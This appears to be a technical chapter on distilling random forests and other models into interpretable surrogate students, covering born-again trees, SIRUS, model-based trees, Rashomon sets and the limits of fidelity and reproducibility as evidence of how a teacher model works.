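More pseudo-data makes refits agree only when the best candidate is far enough ahead for a larger sample to identify it. An analyst can also reduce variation by choosing a different student or a different way of fitting it. If the teacher is a random forest, the analyst can build the student from the forest's trees without drawing any pseudo-data. A linear student usually has only one best fit, so it has no competing structures.

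### Turning a forest into one exact tree

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a forest into a single decision tree that gives the same label as the forest for every possible input. Suppose the forest's trees split on age only at 45 and 60. As age varies, the forest's label can change only at those two values, so the algorithm needs to consider just three age bands. Dividing every feature this way splits the input space into cells, and the forest gives the same label to every input within a cell.

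The algorithm looks for the smallest tree that labels every cell correctly. If $R$ is a region made up of cells, the smallest possible depth of a tree for that region is

$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every cell in } R \text{ has the same label,}\\ 1 + \min_s \max\{\Phi(R_s^{-}),\, \Phi(R_s^{+})\} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where a split $s$ divides $R$ into the two parts $R_s^{-}$ and $R_s^{+}$. The algorithm stores the answer for each region and reuses it whenever the region comes up again. A forest with five cut-offs on each of nine features has about 10 million cells and 800 billion regions. Vidal and colleagues use bounds to skip most of the regions, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Even checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere is NP-hard.

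They tested the algorithm on small forests of ten trees, each with at most three levels of questions. For each of six data sets, they trained ten forests on overlapping parts of the data and found the tree with the fewest leaves for each forest.

| Data set | Leaves in the whole forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Range over ten forests | Leaves after pruning | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
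| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 321–1,717 | 23 | 1,381 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 215 | 60–361 | 14 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 50–345 | 31 | 18 |
| Credit risk | 47 | 39 | 4–107 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 37 | 10–105 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Pulsar candidates | 43 | 12 | 3–19 | 6 | 0.01 |

The breast-cancer data here, with nine features and 683 cases, are different from the cell-nuclei data in earlier sections. Half of the exact trees are far too large to read, even though the forests are much smaller than analysts normally use. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

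For a fixed forest, the exact tree has no Monte Carlo variability, but it still has teacher variability. Any two of the ten training sets for the credit-risk data shared about 89% of their cases, yet the smallest tree had 4 leaves for one forest and 107 for another. Some of this difference comes from the random way forests grow, not from the change in data.

The smallest tree is also not always unique. In an example adapted from one of their proofs, a forest has three trees. One predicts "malignant" if the shape is irregular and "benign" otherwise, another does the same for a spiculated margin, and the third always predicts "malignant". The majority vote is "benign" only when both features are absent. A single tree needs two questions to reproduce this, and either can be at the root. The published algorithm checks the features in order and keeps the first split that achieves the smallest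 size, so a rerun gives the same tree, but swapping two columns of the table could change the root. The result also depends on whether size means the number of leaves or the depth. On the breast-cancer data, the trees with the fewest leaves had 18 levels on average, while the shallowest possible trees had 12.5 levels but 2,279 leaves.

Many of the leaves describe inputs that don't resemble any real case, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore remove any split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case but may disagree on other inputs. In their tests, pruning changed the accuracy on new cases by less than one percentage point.

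A faster version examines 1,000 randomly chosen cells in each region and picks the most informative split. A solver then checks that each leaf has only one label, so the tree still matches the forest exactly. This version took 0.3 seconds on average, and its trees were about 20% larger. Because the cells are chosen at random, two runs could give trees with different structures, even though their predictions would be identical.

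The exact tree copies the forest's labels but not its probabilities, so it would leave out B in the example with features A and B.

### Keeping the rules that recur

An analyst can keep only the patterns that many of a forest's trees share, rather than reproduce the whole forest. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) designed SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) to do this for manufacturers who want to understand why some products fail.

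SIRUS grows a forest whose trees may split a continuous feature only at its deciles, the nine values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Without this restriction, one tree might split at age 59.5 and another at 60.5, and the computer would count two different rules. Every node in every tree then becomes a rule. In data on *Titanic* passengers, for example, one rule gives women in first or second class a 95% chance of survival and everyone else 25%. The computer calculates how often each rule $P$ appears among the $M$ trees,

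$$\hat p(P) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(P \in T_m),$$

where $T_m$ is the set of rules in tree $m$, and keeps the rules whose frequency exceeds a threshold $p_0$. After removing redundant rules, it predicts by averaging the probabilities that the remaining rules give.

The frequency is an average over trees, so growing more trees makes it more precise. Suppose the threshold is 4% and a rule has a 5% chance of appearing in any one tree. The rule would miss the threshold about 18% of the time with 500 trees, the usual size of a forest, but less than 0.1% of the time with 5,000. SIRUS keeps adding trees until two runs on the same data would share 95% of their rules on average, which typically takes about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest. Near ties can still occur, but they are now between a rule's frequency and the threshold.

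Bénard and colleagues prove that, as the number of cases grows, two independent samples will almost certainly give the same list of rules. This result covers changes in the training data, whereas the tests for approximation trees and the generic method hold the teacher fixed. The theorem requires that no rule's limiting frequency equals the threshold, that the number of trees grows without limit, and that each tree uses a shrinking share of the cases. It also requires continuous features, so it does not apply to the yes/no features in the mammography data. The proof does not establish how many cases are enough.

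To measure stability in practice, they compared lists fitted in ten-fold cross-validation, where any two training sets share about 89% of their cases. The measure is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in the two lists. Over 19 data sets, SIRUS scored between 0.55 and 0.87, with an average of 0.73. CART averaged 0.51, and RuleFit, which uses the lasso to select and weight rules from boosted trees, averaged 0.32. All the methods used the same deciles, so the restriction on cut-offs does not explain SIRUS's advantage. CART was more stable than SIRUS on congressional voting records, where it gave the same two rules in every fold and scored 1, while SIRUS scored 0.75.

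The SIRUS lists had between 5 and 24 rules. On heart-disease data their error matched that of an ordinary forest, but on some other data sets it was much higher. Bénard and colleagues also tried weighting the rules with a fitted regression instead of a plain average. This hardly improved accuracy and could make the lists much less stable.

SIRUS seldom keeps a rule with more than two conditions. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) explains this by counting the possible rules. With ten features and 100 cut-offs for each, there are about 2,000 rules with one condition, millions with two and billions with three. Any particular rule with three conditions is therefore too rare to pass the threshold. Leaving these rules out makes the list more stable, but it also means the list cannot describe a pattern that depends on three features together.

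Correlated features could cause a different problem. If half the trees split on radius where the other half split on perimeter, each rule appears half as often as a single rule would. Both rules might then fall below the threshold, and the list would consistently omit something important. If both passed, the reader would see that either measurement works.

SIRUS grows its own forest and takes the probabilities in its rules from observed outcomes, so it is not strictly a distillation method. An analyst could use it to explain an existing teacher by running it on inputs labelled by that teacher, but the published stability figures do not cover that use.

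### Choosing a tree to represent the forest

Another option is to pick one of the forest's own trees. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe the most representative tree as the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. The distance can depend on the trees' predictions or on the features they use. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) gives a version that counts splits near the root more heavily. The score for feature $v$ in tree $i$ is

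$$U_i(v) = \frac{1}{\max_k l_i(k)}\sum_{k:\, s_i(k)=v} \frac{1}{2^{\,l_i(k)-1}},$$

where $s_i(k)$ is the feature used at node $k$ and $l_i(k)$ is the depth of that node. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

This distance handles reordered trees well. If one tree has feature A at the root and B in both branches, and another has them swapped, both trees give each feature a score of ½ (counting the root as depth 1), so the distance between them is zero. But it would also be zero if the trees used different cut-offs or made opposite predictions.

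Choosing the representative tree involves no sampling, so repeating the choice on the same forest gives the same tree. Retraining the forest would produce different trees, and the old representative would probably not be among them. Mairhöfer and colleagues add that the chosen tree may be too deep to read, because trees in a forest usually grow with few limits, and that some of its splits may use features that are pure noise. A single tree can also fail to reflect the variety within the forest, so *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) groups the trees and shows one representative from each group.

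An artificial representative tree is a new tree built to be close to the forest. At each step, the algorithm tries the possible splits and keeps the one that brings the tree closest to the forest. These trees were the most compact of the 12 methods Mairhöfer and colleagues compared. The algorithm is still greedy, so a small change in the forest could alter much of the tree.

### Linear and additive students

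A linear student fitted by least squares has a fixed structure, so only its coefficients can vary. The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of those coefficients, with a single lowest point as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. With more pseudo-data, the fitted coefficients settle at that point. A different sample shifts them slightly but does not replace the whole explanation, as it does when it changes a tree's root.

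In the example with features A and B, the best additive student adds 0.45 to the probability of malignancy for A and 0.35 for B, and every large sample will give nearly these values. However, its predictions are off by 0.025 on each of the four combinations of A and B, because no additive student can match all four exactly.

Correlated features can still trade weight. Suppose radius and perimeter have correlation $\rho$ and both have been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the student's errors, the variance of each coefficient is roughly

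$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and 1,000 pseudo-data points, each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.045, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.006. If both true coefficients are 0.05, one refit might give 0.09 for radius and 0.01 for perimeter, and another might give 0.02 and 0.08. A reader would conclude from the first that radius matters and from the second that perimeter does, although the coefficients sum to 0.10 in both. With 100,000 points, the standard deviation of each coefficient would fall to 0.0045.

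If one feature is an exact multiple of another, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. A ridge penalty makes the solution unique and shares the weight between the two features, but that split is a convention, not something the analyst has learned about the teacher.

The same reasoning applies to additive students with a curve for each feature, but the curves are unique only if two more conditions hold. Each curve must average zero over the inputs, since otherwise a constant could move from one curve to another. No curve may be an exact sum of curves in the other features. If the student also has terms for pairs of features, those terms must not contain anything that a single-feature curve could express. Otherwise, two students could make identical predictions even though an effect appears in the age curve of one and in the term for age and shape of the other.

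Selecting features brings back the instability that Breiman found in regression. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe a linear student fitted by forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. When several features help almost equally, small changes in the data can change which ones are selected. A linear student is stable by design only if it keeps all its features, which makes it hard to read when there are hundreds.

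### Trees with linear models in their leaves

A tree can divide the inputs into a few regions and use a separate linear model in each. Ideally, the splits capture the interactions between features, and each linear model describes how individual features matter within its region. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compare four algorithms that build such trees. They differ in how they choose a split:

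- SLIM tries every feature and every cut-off, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error.
- GUIDE fits one linear model to the node and checks whether its errors tend to be positive for some values of a feature and negative for others. It also tests pairs of features for interactions. It picks the feature with the strongest statistical evidence and only then searches for a cut-off.
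- MOB sorts the cases by each feature in turn and tests whether the coefficients of the linear model stay the same along the way. It splits on the feature where they change most clearly, at the cut-off that gives the smallest error.
- CTree tests for a direct association between each feature and the same signs of changing coefficients. It also uses a test to choose the cut-off. It is better than MOB at detecting gradual changes but worse at detecting abrupt ones.

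MOB and CTree stop splitting when the evidence for another split is no longer statistically significant, while SLIM and GUIDE stop when another split would improve the fit too little.

The comparison used simulated data with 1,000 training cases and 100 runs for each setting. In one simulation, the outcome was $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise, so the effect of $x_2$ changed smoothly with $x_3$. In another, the effect of $x_2$ differed among four distinct subgroups. The table shows the results when the teacher was XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Fidelity is the average $R^2$ on test cases.

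| Student and stopping threshold | Smooth interaction: leaves | Fidelity | Subgroups: leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM, 0.10 | 2–14 | 0.981 | 4 | 0.987 |
| SLIM, 0.05 | 8–17 | 0.991 | 4 | 0.987 |
| GUIDE, 0.05 | 8–17 | 0.991 | 4 | 0.987 |
| MOB, 0.05 | 11–15 | 0.991 | 13–16 | 0.977 |
| CTree, 0.05 | 11–17 | 0.990 | 10–16 | 0.956 |

No algorithm was the most stable in every setting. When the data had subgroups, SLIM and GUIDE found the four regions every time, while MOB and CTree mostly split on $x_2$ itself and needed many more leaves. When the interaction was smooth, and so had no true boundaries, MOB's trees varied least in size.

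### Why SLIM's size varied so much

The range of 2 to 14 leaves probably reflects the stopping rule more than how SLIM chooses splits. According to *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023), the master's thesis behind the comparison, the rule requires a split to improve the fit by at least a set fraction of the improvement from the split above it. In the smooth simulation, the best split of any node removes three-quarters of the node's squared error and leaves an eighth in each half. The next split can therefore improve the fit by only an eighth (12.5%) as much as the previous one.

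With a threshold of 15%, SLIM should stop after one split, and it averaged 2.3 leaves. With a threshold of 5%, it should keep splitting until the nodes reach the minimum size of 50 cases, and it averaged 14.3 leaves. With a threshold of 10%, it averaged 7.3 leaves. This threshold is so close to the improvement of 12.5% that small random differences can decide whether each node splits, much like the near tie in SIRUS. Herbinger and colleagues seem to describe the threshold as a fraction of the node's error, but that rule would have allowed splitting to continue at all three settings. They suggest that tuning the threshold or pruning the finished tree could make SLIM and GUIDE more stable.

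A constant number of leaves also doesn't guarantee a good student. In the subgroup simulation, SLIM with a threshold of 15% had exactly two leaves in every run, but its fidelity was only 0.83.

### How much of the variation came from the teacher?

The teacher was almost certainly refitted in each run. Herbinger and colleagues drew new data every time, and XGBoost fitted the outcomes better on the training cases (an average $R^2$ of 0.986) than on the test cases (0.977). A teacher trained once and held fixed would have done equally well on both, since both would have been new to it. The ranges in the table therefore combine variation from refitting the teacher with variation from the student's own sample, so they do not measure how much an analyst's explanation of one fixed teacher would change. The students also learned only from the 1,000 training cases, without pseudo-data.

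The type of teacher also matters. When a smooth additive model with interaction terms replaced XGBoost in the subgroup simulation, it blurred the boundaries between the subgroups. At the same threshold of 0.05, the number of leaves then ranged from 4 to 16 for SLIM and from 4 to 13 for GUIDE.

Herbinger and colleagues also used the Rand index to measure how similarly two trees group the same cases. In the smooth simulation with XGBoost, MOB and CTree gave more similar groups than SLIM and GUIDE when the trees were small, but not when they were large. In a third simulation, which mixed smooth interactions with subgroups, MOB and CTree were again more stable on average. They compared only trees with the same number of leaves, which leaves out the most obvious differences, such as one tree having 2 leaves and another 14.

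### Stable choices that come from bias

An algorithm can also make the same choice repeatedly because it favours certain kinds of features. Loibl simulated outcomes unrelated to any feature and recorded which feature each algorithm split on. SLIM preferred numerical features with many possible cut-offs. The other three chose evenly among numerical features, but unevenly when she added yes/no and categorical features. In another test, a yes/no feature and a six-category feature defined equally strong interactions, and GUIDE always split on the yes/no feature first. A reader who saw the same first split in every refit would wrongly conclude that the yes/no feature mattered more.

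Fitting a tree to a teacher's predictions instead of the raw data can reduce some errors. Loibl repeated the smooth simulation with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$, which is not part of the interaction, and $x_3$, which is. When fitted directly to the data, 33% of SLIM trees and 45% of GUIDE trees wrongly split on $x_1$. None did when fitted to the predictions of a linear model, but that model had the correct interaction built in. A forest trained on correlated features might use $x_1$ in place of $x_3$, and an accurate student would then copy the mistake.

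More flexible leaf models can make the tree much simpler. In a simulation with curved effects and an XGBoost teacher, SLIM trees with straight-line models in their leaves had between 2 and 33 leaves, and about 61% of their splits were needed only because straight lines could not fit the curved effects. With splines (flexible curves) instead, the trees had between one and three leaves, and every split was on a feature involved in an interaction. But the reader then has to interpret plotted curves rather than a short formula.

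## Does a faithful and reproducible student show how the teacher works?

A student can match its teacher's predictions on every known case, keep the same structure in every refit, and still misrepresent how the teacher makes those predictions. This is because neither fidelity nor reproducibility requires the student to use the same features as its teacher.

### Matching every prediction with the wrong feature

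Suppose a teacher predicts that a breast mass is malignant whenever the mean radius of its cell nuclei is above 15 micrometres, and uses no other feature. In the available records, the perimeter is always within 2% of 6.28 times the radius, and no mass has a mean radius between 14.5 and 15.5. A student that predicts malignancy whenever the perimeter is above 94.2 will agree with the teacher on every record, because a radius of 14.5 or less gives a perimeter of at most 92.9 and a radius of 15.5 or more gives at least 95.4.

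The student can be reproducible too. If the auditor's table of predictions has a column for perimeter but none for radius, every refit will split on perimeter. Even if the table has both columns, the two splits tie exactly on these records, so a program that keeps the first split it finds will always choose perimeter when that column comes first.

The error matters when one measurement changes without the other. If new imaging software reported every perimeter 5% too high, the teacher's predictions would stay the same, but the student would start to classify a typical mass with a mean radius of 14.5 as malignant. An analyst who can query the teacher can check for this problem in advance by changing the perimeter and leaving the radius alone. No real nuclei could have the altered measurements, but the teacher's response would show which measurement it uses. Impossible inputs like these may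 be the only way to separate two features that always change together, though they are a poor basis for describing how a teacher classifies patients.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested local explanations in this way. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on red wine quality ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. They then used LIME to rank the features behind each prediction, shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and recorded how far the model's prediction moved. For the houses, shifting the top-ranked feature moved the prediction no more than shifting the bottom-ranked one in 6% of cases. For the wines, which have 11 correlated chemical measurements, this happened in 20% of cases. Between a quarter and a third of the features that LIME scored as nearly irrelevant still noticeably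 changed the prediction or the explanation when shifted.

### Do students that predict like a forest use the same features?

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of making a random forest readable, using 11 simulations and 67 benchmark data sets. They measured how similar each student was to the forest in its predictions, which is fidelity, and in its structure. Structural similarity compares the variables the student uses with those the forest's individual trees split on, ignoring the order of the splits and their cut-offs.

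No method was best on every measure. On the 28 data sets with a numerical outcome, SLIM, which fits linear models in the leaves of a tree, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23. On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees, which selects short rules from the forest's trees, was best on average. The most representative tree, a single tree taken from the forest, had the highest structural similarity, but its predictions for numerical outcomes were comparatively far from the forest's.

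In one simulation, each case had 20 yes/no features, and the outcome depended on whether exactly one of the first two was present. RuleFit, which combines rules and linear terms, matched the forest's predictions most closely but had low structural similarity to it. A reader would therefore have learned little from RuleFit's fidelity about which features the forest's trees split on.

In another simulation, 8 of 100 variables affected the outcome and the other 92 were noise. The table shows the median share of each group that appeared in the student over 100 repetitions.

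| Student | Share of the 8 real variables used | Share of the 92 noise variables used |
|---|---|---|
| Most representative tree | 100% | 100% |
| Linear model | 100% | 24% |
| Node harvest (a weighted set of overlapping rules) | 87.5% | 0% |
| SIRUS | 75% | 0% |
| RuleFit | 62.5% | 0% |

Mairhöfer and colleagues consider a student more reliable if it leaves out the noise variables. That is sensible if the reader wants a cleaner picture of the data. However, the most representative tree splits on noise variables, and it is one of the forest's own trees, so a student that omits them gives a less complete picture of the forest. The representative tree is not a practical alternative, since it made 671 splits and had the lowest prediction similarity of any method in this simulation.

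Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that prediction similarity isn't enough to explain a forest, and that analysts should also consider structural similarity and complexity. Their evidence does not cover near-interchangeable features such as radius and perimeter, because their simulation of correlated variables used a correlation of only 0.3. They also leave measuring stability for future work, although they advise analysts to choose the simplest *stable* student that performs about as well as the more flexible ones.

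Even a student that uses only the forest's own features can give a misleading picture of how the forest works. In the refits on the breast-cancer data described earlier, 94% of the stabilised student trees had worst radius at the root. But a forest with the usual settings chooses each split from about five of the 30 features, picked at random, so any one feature is available at the root of about one tree in six. Most of the forest's trees must therefore split first on a different feature. The forest has no single first question for the student to reproduce, although the student's root question can still be a good summary of the trees' combined predictions.

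### What happens when the teacher is retrained?

The tests for approximation trees and the generic method both hold the forest fixed, and the researchers who developed them leave open whether the explanation would survive retraining. Let $p_s(T)$ be the probability that distilling teacher $T$ gives a student with structure $s$. Two refits of the same teacher have the same structure with average probability

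$$A_{\text{same}} = \mathbb{E}_T \sum_s p_s(T)^2,$$

while refits of two independently trained teachers have the same structure with probability

$$A_{\text{different}} = \sum_s \big(\mathbb{E}_T\, p_s(T)\big)^2 .$$

The difference between them is $\sum_s \mathrm{Var}_T\big(p_s(T)\big)$, which measures how much the students' structures depend on the particular teacher. Stabilisation raises the first probability towards 1 but may hardly change the second.

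Suppose 60% of the forests an analyst could train slightly favour a split on radius, and the other 40% slightly favour perimeter. In this example, stabilisation raises the chance that a refitted student splits on the feature its forest favours from 75% to 100%.

| | Two refits of the same forest agree | Refits of two separately trained forests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Without stabilisation | 62.5% | 50.5% |
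| With stabilisation | 100% | 52% |

An analyst with one forest would see perfect reproducibility, but another analyst with a forest trained on different patients would get a different root almost half the time. More pseudo-data would not help, since each student's root already reflects its own forest correctly.

The exact trees that Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer computed are a real example of the same problem. Each tree matches its forest on every possible input. But on the credit-risk data, the trees differed greatly in size from one forest to the next, even though the forests' training sets largely overlapped.

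Whether an explanation must also hold for other forests trained for the same task depends on what it is used for. An auditor who wants to know how a county's deployed forest treats defendants needs an accurate description of that forest only. A doctor who reads the tree to learn which features distinguish malignant masses needs an explanation that also holds for other forests. So does a hospital that retrains its forest every year and doesn't want its printed explanations to change without a medical reason.

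An analyst can estimate the effect by training forests on many bootstrap samples and distilling them all with the same stabilised procedure. The share of forests that lead to each root question then reflects both teacher variability and any remaining Monte Carlo variability. This takes a lot of computation. It may also exaggerate the variation, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, and a forest trained on it may be less stable than the one in use.

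In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) retrained the models but explained them with SHAP scores rather than students. On five public data sets, they selected the best-performing of 17 kinds of model, then trained them on subsets that started at 16 cases and doubled in size. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied greatly. With more, the scores from different models gradually converged on the same important features, and scores from ensembles that averaged several models were often more consistent than those from single models. Trees would need more than 128 cases to be stable, because a change in the data that shifts an importance score only slightly can change which feature a tree uses for its root split.

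### Comparing students of two teachers

If a hospital retrains its forest and distils both versions separately, the two trees may look entirely different even where the forests agree. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a joint surrogate tree, which describes both teachers. The analyst labels the same cases with each teacher and grows one tree, choosing at each node the split that works best for both sets of labels together. When one teacher's labels are all the same, or a single split could separate them perfectly, the tree divides into two subtrees, one for each teacher. The teachers disagree where leaves overlap but have different labels.

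On breast-cancer data, a joint tree for a logistic regression and a random forest splits first on a feature that appears to be worst perimeter, judging by its position and its cut-off of 116.05. The two models give different labels when this feature is between 116.05 and 118.85 and another feature is below 0.1. The tree therefore shows which borderline patients would get a different result if the hospital switched from one model to the other.

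Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 26 pairs of models from 13 data sets. Joint trees needed an average of 21 rules to describe the disagreements, compared with 337 for separately fitted trees. When joint trees flagged a disagreement, they were about as likely to be right as the separate trees, but their recall, the share of real disagreements they found, was 23% lower on average. The table shows four of the pairs.

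| Data set | Models compared | Cases on which they disagree | Disagreements found by separate trees | By the joint tree | Rules in separate trees | In the joint tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Neural network, boosted trees | 20% | 88% | 88% | 70 | 18 |
| HELOC credit | Boosted trees, random forest | 17% | 19% | 6% | 234 | 15 |
| MAGIC telescope | Neural network, decision tree | 11% | 36% | 17% | 283 | 11 |
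| Waveform | Neural network, random forest | 11% | 32% | 2% | 725 | 9 |

These results suggest that the method would work poorly on retrained forests. Haldar and colleagues give their fullest results for eight data sets. In these results, five pairs of models disagreed on 17% of cases or fewer, and the joint tree found between 2% and 17% of their disagreements. Two forests trained on overlapping records will often disagree on even fewer cases. Haldar and colleagues mention retraining as a reason to compare models, but most of their benchmark pairs were two different types of model rather than the same forest before and after retraining.

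Haldar and colleagues deliberately bias the algorithm towards shared splits, because a tree with a common top is easier to read. A shared root is therefore not evidence that both teachers rely most on the feature it splits on.

The method was more useful in a case study from advertising, where a company had changed a model to correct a bias. The original model predicted too many purchases among people who did not own their homes. The joint tree showed that for non-homeowners outside the 25–34 age range, the corrected model predicted purchases that the original had not, so the correction had made the overestimate worse for that group.

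### One stable student or all the near-equal ones?

Stabilisation can also mislead when there is only one teacher, because it hides near ties. Two trees may differ in fidelity by only 0.2 percentage points, yet with enough pseudo-data the better one will be selected in practically every refit. A reader who sees the same root in 100 refits will probably assume that the other candidates were clearly worse.

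Reporting how often each structure appeared does not solve this. If 94% of refits start with radius and 6% with perimeter, the reader learns that perimeter is a plausible alternative. Ten times as much pseudo-data might reduce the 6% to zero, although the two trees would be exactly as close in fidelity as before. The frequencies show whether the analyst drew enough pseudo-data to identify the better tree. To judge how much better it is, the reader needs the difference in fidelity.

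The alternative is to report every student that is good enough. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman brought the name into statistics in 2001 for models that predict equally well but give different accounts of which features matter. For students $g$ of a fixed teacher $h$, chosen from the class $G$ of students within the size limit, the set is

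$$\Big\{\, g \in G : L(g,h) \le \min_{g' \in G} L(g',h) + \varepsilon \,\Big\},$$

where $L$ is the disagreement with the teacher and $\varepsilon$ is how much fidelity the analyst considers negligible. The number of pseudo-data points affects how accurately the analyst can find this set, but not which students belong in it.

There are still good reasons to report a single student. Fifty near-equal trees are not much easier to read than the forest, and many of them would differ only in a cut-off or in the order of their splits. A patient who asks why the forest classified her mass as malignant needs one answer, and the next patient with the same measurements should get the same one. Fixing the procedure in advance also makes it harder for the analyst to pick whichever near-equal student makes the teacher look best.

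Showing the set of near-equal trees matters more when the student is used as evidence about the teacher. An auditor who finds no split on race in the best tree should know whether a tree with 0.1 points less fidelity has one. If some near-equal trees split on race and others do not, fidelity cannot settle, at this tree size, whether the forest uses race. The auditor should then test the forest directly, for instance by changing the recorded race and checking whether the prediction changes.

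The analyst can combine the two approaches by publishing the best student and summarising the rest of the set beside it, listing the features that every near-equal student uses and those that can replace each other. For the breast-cancer forest, the analyst might note that trees starting with worst radius or worst perimeter fit almost equally well. The doctor can then see that the size of the nucleus matters and that the choice between these two ways of measuring it doesn't mean much.

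Spieker and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret agreement within a Rashomon set. Their sets contained teachers rather than students, with 16 models for the house prices and 27 for the wines. For the wines, LIME gave the same top feature for practically all 27 models on every test case. For the houses, pairs of models differed in their top feature in only 3% of comparisons. SHAP gave different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons. Spieker and colleagues cannot tell whether one feature dominates in all these models or whether LIME's simple linear students hide real differences between them.

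The other results don't settle whether LIME missed differences between the models. LIME's rankings matched the models' actual sensitivity slightly better than SHAP's did, which counts against that idea. But that comparison measures how well each explanation fits its own model, not how well it captures differences between models. The house-price models were also all boosted trees, so some agreement is to be expected.

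When two models' explanations named different top features, this usually didn't reflect a difference in behaviour. If it did, each model would be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. Under SHAP, at least one of these two comparisons failed in 76% of cases for the houses and 66% for the wines. If each comparison were a coin toss, the figure would be 75%. Listing many near-equal explanations can therefore exaggerate the differences between models, just as a single stable explanation can hide them.

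### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis reported active brain regions. They had tested so many locations that a few appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI systems have a similar weakness, since many produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with assumptions and uncertainty.

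It separates four ways in which an explanation can fail, and each has a counterpart in distillation:

- **Estimation error** is variation due to limited data or random seeds. Monte Carlo variability is an example, and stabilisation addresses it.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best allowed explanation fits badly, as when no three-level tree can imitate the forest well.
- **Non-identifiability** means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the radius and perimeter students.
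- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim** occurs when an analyst measures agreement in predictions and then makes a claim about how the teacher computes them.

The paper considers the third failure the most fundamental, because better estimates of uncertainty do not remove it. It describes any method of explanation by the questions it puts to the system, the explanations it allows and the way it measures error. In distillation, the questions are inputs $q$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and the error of student $g$ is

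$$L_\mu(g) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(h(q),\,g(q)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ measures the disagreement on one input. The task is identifiable if exactly one student has the lowest error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore. On realistic nuclei, the radius student and the perimeter student both have an error of zero, so the task is not identifiable. Adding an impossible nucleus with a radius of 13 and a perimeter of 100 rules out the perimeter student, because the teacher calls it benign and the student calls it malignant.

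If some student matches the teacher exactly, asking the teacher more questions can only shrink the set of students that match all its answers. But a small tree almost never matches a forest exactly, and then more questions can change which student fits best instead of narrowing the choice. Trees that differ only in the order of their splits give the same answers to every question, so the analyst can only treat them as the same explanation.

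Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help either. The paper gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one that mentions only B. They are equally short, so we can't choose between them by simplicity, and both are incomplete. If an analyst forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B cannot account for. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation with only A, so the explanation has to mention both units. A forest in which half the trees use radius and the other half use perimeter is similar, and the shortest tree that imitates it will mention only one of them.

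The paper's test for false discoveries runs the same method on systems known to lack the mechanism in question. If $B$ such systems give scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ and the real system gives $T_{\text{obs}}$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 comparison systems, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, so the test can be fairly cheap.

In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive from the internal activations of BERT, a language model. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated this with 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model gave results that were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. A similar experiment on parts of speech found a difference only in the middle layers.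 Classifiers can succeed on random layers partly because these layers preserve some of the information already in the words. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the final layers of another language model did clearly beat their random counterparts, so a trained model can pass this test.

These experiments all use neural networks, and none involves distilled trees, but the same idea would apply to a forest. An analyst could shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, train a forest on the shuffled records and distil it into a tree. The forest would have learned only noise, but it would still be a fixed function, so enough pseudo-data should produce a reproducible tree wherever the best splits are not tied. That tree would describe the forest correctly but contain no information about cancer, so reproducibility cannot show that a forest has learned anything real.

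To test whether the forest uses a particular feature, such as perimeter, the analyst could train a second forest without the perimeter column, then distil it into a student that is allowed to split on perimeter. If this student uses perimeter about as often as a student of the original forest does, then a split on perimeter is no evidence that the original forest uses it.

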